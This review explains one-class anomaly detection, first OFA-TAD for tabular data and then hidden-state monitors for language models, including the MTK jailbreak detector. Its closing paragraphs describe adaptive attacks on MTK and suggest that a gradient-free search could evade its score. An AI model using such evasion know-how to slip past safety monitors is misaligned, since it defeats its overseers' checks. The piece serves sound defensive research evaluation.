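No equivalent of CLIP covers every kind of table, because columns mean different things in different tables. In *Towards One-for-All Anomaly Detection for Tabular Data*, Li and colleagues get around this by describing each row only by its distances from its 80 nearest normal neighbours. Their detector, OFA-TAD, learns from seven tables which patterns of distances indicate an anomaly, then scores rows from other tables without further training. Its negatives come from four fixed recipes:

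- **Extrapolation** continues the line from one normal row through another. With values of 2 and 4, going half as far again gives 5.
- **Interpolation** mixes two rows from different clusters, such as an idling reading and a full-load one.
- **Noise** adds random errors to a row.
- **Masking** hides some of a row's features.

Li and colleagues tested OFA-TAD on 34 tables from ADBench, a collection of anomaly-detection datasets. It averaged an AUROC of 0.835, the highest of ten methods, and the next best, DRL, averaged 0.818. Nearest-neighbour distance alone, which needs no training, reached 0.800, followed by isolation forest at 0.781 and Deep SVDD at 0.751. The other nine methods had the advantage of learning from each test table separately.

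No method was best on every table. OFA-TAD had the best score on nine tables and tied for best on another, but isolation forest beat it by 0.06 on credit-card fraud, and DisentAD, another neural method, beat it by 0.23 on a table of glass samples. These averages depend on which tables are chosen. DRL, for example, averaged 0.851 on the 36 tables that Ye and colleagues used to test LLM-DAS.

Leaving out one recipe at a time shows which negatives mattered. The last column is the area under the precision-recall curve.

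| Recipe left out | AUROC | Precision-recall area |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.835 | 0.663 |
| Noise | 0.820 | 0.601 |
| Extrapolation | 0.819 | 0.606 |
| Interpolation | 0.832 | 0.661 |
| Masking | 0.830 | 0.648 |

Noise and extrapolation, which move rows away from the normal data, contributed most. Each recipe is a few lines of arithmetic and, unlike a GAN's generator, cannot converge to a copy of the data. But Li and colleagues did not compare the recipes with a trained generator, so harder negatives might still improve the detector. OFA-TAD's lead over nearest-neighbour distance also does not isolate the value of the negatives, because OFA-TAD learned from seven additional tables and combined several ways of measuring distance.

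### One-class monitors for language models

One-class detectors can also monitor a language model's hidden states, the lists of numbers that each of its layers computes for a text. Pan (2026), in *Conversational Context Classification*, fitted one-class support vector machines to the hidden states of two small models, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen2.5 3B, to detect when a conversation leaves its intended subject. Pan trained the detectors on 20 on-topic texts, which were about machine learning or AI safety, and tested them on 10 on-topic and 10 off-topic texts.

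Pan reports very good results for several layers but gives the scores only in plots. The test had only 10 off-topic texts, so a single error changes the detection rate by ten percentage points. It was also easy, since one of those texts asked for a margarita recipe. Pan used labelled off-topic examples to choose the threshold, so the method was not strictly one-class, and did not test it against an attacker.

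*Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) provides a larger test. Its detector, MTK, is designed to detect jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model answer a request it would normally refuse. At each layer, MTK ranks a set of reference prompts by how close their hidden states are to the new prompt's, and records where the nearest harmless ones rank. An isolation forest fitted only to harmless prompts then flags unusual sequences of ranks.

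Neither MTK nor Pan's detector trains on generated negatives. MTK's reference set contains 800 real harmful prompts and 800 harmless ones, but MTK needs no examples of jailbreaks. *TrajGuard* (2026) fits one distribution to the hidden states of harmless prompts and another to those of harmful prompts.

MTK's AUROC averaged 0.940 over ten kinds of jailbreak and four language models. It scored highest of eight detectors in 31 of the 40 combinations. Zhang and colleagues also measured false alarms on harmless prompts that contain alarming words, such as a question about baking a bomb-shaped cake. The table gives results for one kind of jailbreak.

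| Detector | Jailbreaks caught | False alarms, ordinary prompts | False alarms, alarming words |
|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 95% | 5% | 2% |
| SmoothLLM | 95% | 6% | 4% |
| HiddenDetect | 83% | 5% | 6% |
| SelfDefend | 99% | 4% | 55% |

The low false-alarm rate on prompts with alarming words may partly reflect the choice of reference prompts. A quarter of MTK's harmless references came from OR-Bench, which also supplied the alarming-word prompts in the test. Many of its harmful references came from the collection the researchers used to build the jailbreaks. A test on prompts from unrelated collections would show how well the results carry over.

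MTK caught 85% of jailbreaks on average when attackers knew how the detector worked. The description of the experiment names Llama 2 as the target model, but the paper's introduction attributes the figure to Vicuna. An attack succeeds only if it gets a harmful answer and escapes detection. On average, 7% of attacks on MTK succeeded, with a maximum of 19% in any setting, compared with an average of 74% for four earlier detectors that use a model's internal signals.

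Zhang and colleagues' three adaptive attacks are weaker tests of MTK than they may appear, because they optimise stand-ins for its score rather than the score itself. MTK's ranks have no usable gradient, but an attack that doesn't need gradients could search the score directly.
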